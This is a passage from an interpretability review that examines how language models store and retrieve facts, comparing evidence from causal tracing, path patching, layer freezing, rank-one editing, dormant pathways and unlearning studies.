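Another approach works backwards from the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) examines which weights to change in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to make them forget or replace a fact.

Their method for CounterFact relies on path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, this replaces only what one chosen later component receives from an earlier one. The procedure has two steps:

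1. Patch the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output, and measure the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The components with large effects make up the extraction mechanism.
2. Patch the paths from each MLP to the extraction mechanism, and measure the change again. The MLPs with large effects are the lookup MLPs.

An early MLP may have almost no direct effect on the model's output but still matter a great deal, because the extraction mechanism uses the MLP's output. The second step can find such an MLP.

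Guo and colleagues used a simpler method for a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. They trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's state after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, all in roughly the first quarter of the network.

Causal tracing often selected different weights. In Gemma-7B it favoured late MLPs for both datasets. It selected some of the early lookup MLPs in Gemma-2-9B, but on CounterFact it selected none of them in the other two models. For one edit of 16 CounterFact facts, it selected components containing 36.4% of the parameters in the lookup MLPs and 30.0% of those in the extraction MLPs.

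This seems to contradict the tracing studies that found an early or middle MLP peak. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues gave each component a single score for all positions, because they were choosing weights to edit and the same weights are used at every position. Meng and colleagues scored each position separately. With a single score, a late MLP that matters at the end of the prompt can outrank an early one that matters only at the last subject token.

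The path results support the hypothesis's claim about layers if "middle" is changed to "early". They are weaker evidence for its claim about modules. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represents an athlete's sport. They left these heads out of the selection, partly because Geva and colleagues had already attributed most of this role to the MLPs.

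### The layers a subject has to pass through

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked how much processing the subject of a prompt needs before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each.

They began by copying the subject's state from one layer into all the layers above it. This stopped the model from processing the subject's tokens any further, while the rest of the prompt continued as usual. On average, they could freeze the subject at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen without changing the answer. A few facts required 15 or even 20 layers of processing.

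This agrees well with other results for LLaMA models. Huang and colleagues found a noise-tracing peak at layer 4 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and Guo and colleagues' probes pointed to layers 2 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. The freezing test uses neither noise nor a replacement subject, so corruption alone can't explain the early site in these models. However, the subject representation frozen at layer 4 may not yet carry the answer. Later heads could supply the link from the subject to the attribute, as some appear to do in GPT-2 XL.

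#### Skipping layers

Hochman and colleagues next tested which early layers the subject needs. They let its state pass through a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with the states of another subject. In their example, the prompt asks for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, and the skipped layers hold the states of Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", the subject didn't need the skipped layers.

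They repeated this, each time skipping as many layers as possible, until they had a path that still gave the answer.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second, different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts therefore need several layers, which fits the finding that restoring a single MLP in GPT-2 XL has almost no effect. The second paths also suggest that other layers can do much of the same work, which is compatible with the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that many middle MLPs could store the same fact equally well. But Hochman and colleagues point out that the model may never use these second paths in an ordinary run.

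The replacement subject also affected the result. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the original subject's own most recent state, the second path in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, though the number of steps hardly changed. They suggest that the conflicting information about Bill Gates had made the model compute the answer earlier. A replacement made of ordinary states can therefore still shift the depth at which recall appears to happen.

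Later tokens often use earlier states of the subject as well as the finished one. Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the state from the end of the path, but filled all the lower layers with the other subject's states. LLaMA then lost the answer for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen for 56.1%. For those facts, no single layer held all the information the model needed.

#### Recognising the name or retrieving the fact

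Another test bears on whether the early layers identify the subject or retrieve its properties. Hochman and colleagues took the state of the last subject token at each step of the path and inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to spell out a name. LLaMA produced the full name from at least one of these states in only 12.9% of cases, and Qwen in 9.1%.

If the early layers mainly assembled the name, we might expect the name to come out more often. I would treat this result as only weak evidence against the name-assembly account, because a state could identify Angela Merkel well enough for the rest of the model without letting it write "Angela Merkel".

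The study's results support a role for an early range of layers. But because it patched whole layers at all of the subject's tokens, it can't separate the effects of MLPs from those of attention, or the effect of the last subject token from those of the others.

### Editing one matrix

The storage claim is about the weights, which the attention and path experiments do not change. Meng and colleagues tested the claim with rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a key-value memory.

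Let $k^*$ be the key for the Eiffel Tower, and suppose a researcher wants the model to say that the tower is in Rome. Gradient descent finds an MLP output $v^*$ at the last subject token that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit then changes the matrix so that the key produces this output:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k^*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k^*$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

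$$\frac{u^\top k}{u^\top k^*}$$

of the full change. If this fraction is 0.02 for the Louvre, the edit shifts the output for the Louvre by 2% of the shift for the Eiffel Tower. The name "rank-one" refers to the added matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector.

Meng and colleagues found that these edits worked well in the middle layers, and better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. But the formula works for any matrix $W$, whether or not it held the old fact, as long as $u^\top k^*$ isn't zero. A successful edit shows that the rest of the model responds to this MLP's output at this token, which is a weaker claim than that the MLP stored the fact.

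### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

If editing succeeds because a layer stores the fact, it should work best where tracing finds the largest effect for that particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested this with the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. They made rank-one edits at nine different layers and measured success by

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}$$

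which is 1 when the edited model is certain of the new answer. For the tracing effect, they restored five MLP outputs at a time after noise and took the largest effect over all tokens.

The two measures were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found a larger effect. Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

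| Type of edit | Edited layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one, original wording | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Rank-one, reworded prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers on noised prompts | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

Rank-one edits averaged above 96% success at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation in the first row probably comes from the difference between that layer and the rest. This leaves little for tracing to explain and makes the row's figures less striking than they look. The reworded prompts and the fine-tuning results are more informative because success varied more, but even there, knowing the tracing effect added at most about three percentage points.

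The last row is the best result for tracing. In that experiment, Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, the same kind of input that causal tracing uses. They attribute the stronger relationship to the noise in the input. This is compatible with the concern that noise tracing describes noised runs better than ordinary ones, although three points of variance is weak evidence.

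They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also replaced tracing with a test that sets the subject's MLP outputs to zero in a clean run, and this predicted edit success no better. They didn't test localization by token replacement, so the study doesn't show whether that would predict edit success better.

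#### Why a layer can work without storing the fact

Hase and colleagues propose an explanation in which an edit at one layer overrides what several others have built up. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the logit of "Paris". An edit at layer 15 that adds 8 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer, even though layer 15 never held anything about the Eiffel Tower.

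Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. If the subject's state has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed by disrupting or redirecting any step the answer depends on, even if the model doesn't retrieve the fact there.

Neither explanation makes the tracing results wrong. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows which states carry information, while editing shows where to intervene. By the same argument, successful edits lose most of their value as evidence for the storage claim.

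### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way for an edit to succeed in the wrong place. They mainly study a finer kind of patching, which copies only the part of a state that lies along one direction.

To illustrate the problem, suppose an MLP has two hidden neurons. The first has different activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but the second weight matrix gives it zero weight, so it doesn't affect the output. The second neuron would make "Paris" a more likely answer if it were active, but it is inactive for both landmarks.

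| | First neuron | Second neuron | Push towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, with the whole Eiffel Tower state copied in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, with only the diagonal direction copied in | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal direction mixes the two neurons equally. The landmarks differ along it because of the first neuron, but copying that difference also switches on the second. This moves the answer towards "Paris" through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, one that neither prompt normally uses.

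A rank-one edit can do the same thing. The original matrix in this example has weights of 0 and 1 for the two neurons. Changing them to −1 and 1 pushes the Colosseum towards "Paris" by 1, as the diagonal patch did. The original matrix contributed nothing to either answer, so the edit can't have overwritten a stored fact. The edit needed only a neuron that distinguishes the landmarks and an output that later layers respond to.

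Real MLPs have many directions along which this could happen. In GPT-2 XL, the second matrix turns 6,400 hidden values into 1,600 outputs, so at least 4,800 independent directions in the hidden values have no effect on the output. The hidden values probably differ between subjects along some of these directions. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along a single direction has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit, and they offer this as an explanation for the results in GPT-J.

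Their argument shows that an edit can work even if the edited weights don't contain the fact, but not that any particular edit works this way. It also applies less to causal tracing than to editing, because tracing copies a component's whole output. In the table, copying the whole state correctly shows that this MLP contributes nothing.

### Edits that survive a change of format

Guo and colleagues argue that localization can still help editing if it finds the right components. They trained only the selected weights by ordinary gradient descent, then tested the model in formats not used in training. In one experiment, they tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. Lower numbers in the table mean more thorough forgetting.

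| Weights they trained | Correct on the original prompt | Correct on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components chosen by causal tracing mostly suppressed the answer in one format. Training the lookup MLPs did much better, but so did training the whole model. The advantage of choosing the right layers was clearer when Guo and colleagues edited the model to associate individual athletes with a new sport. Editing the lookup MLPs beat the other approaches by more than 40% on multiple-choice questions about the new sport.

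They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup MLPs. However, models edited without localization or at randomly chosen weights were competitive with those edited at the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the test couldn't separate the methods.

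Guo and colleagues offer another result as evidence that the lookup MLPs are the source of the knowledge. After edits to these MLPs, probes in the early layers found less information about the original sport than after other edits. This is partly because changing the weights of a late layer can't alter the states before it, so a probe in layer 5 will still find the original sport however well the late edit works.

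The robust edits are still better evidence about storage than a successful edit on a single prompt, and they are consistent with early MLPs supplying the sport. But an edit that made an early MLP represent a basketball player as a golfer would also carry over to every format, even if a later component stored the link between the player and the sport. The results are evidence that many kinds of answer depend on an early step, but they don't show that the weights at that step contain the fact.

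In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (October 2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on invented capitals, using sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed 99.5% of those sentences correctly but none of the prompts written as "- Capital of X:", which is another reason to test more than one format.

The model still contained the facts. When Jang and colleagues copied the state just before the answer from the first kind of prompt into the second, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. So the last subject token can carry the information the model needs, while the end of the prompt determines whether the model gives the answer. The model was small and learned these facts in fine-tuning. Facts from its original training, which appear in many wordings, may be less sensitive to the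 prompt's format.
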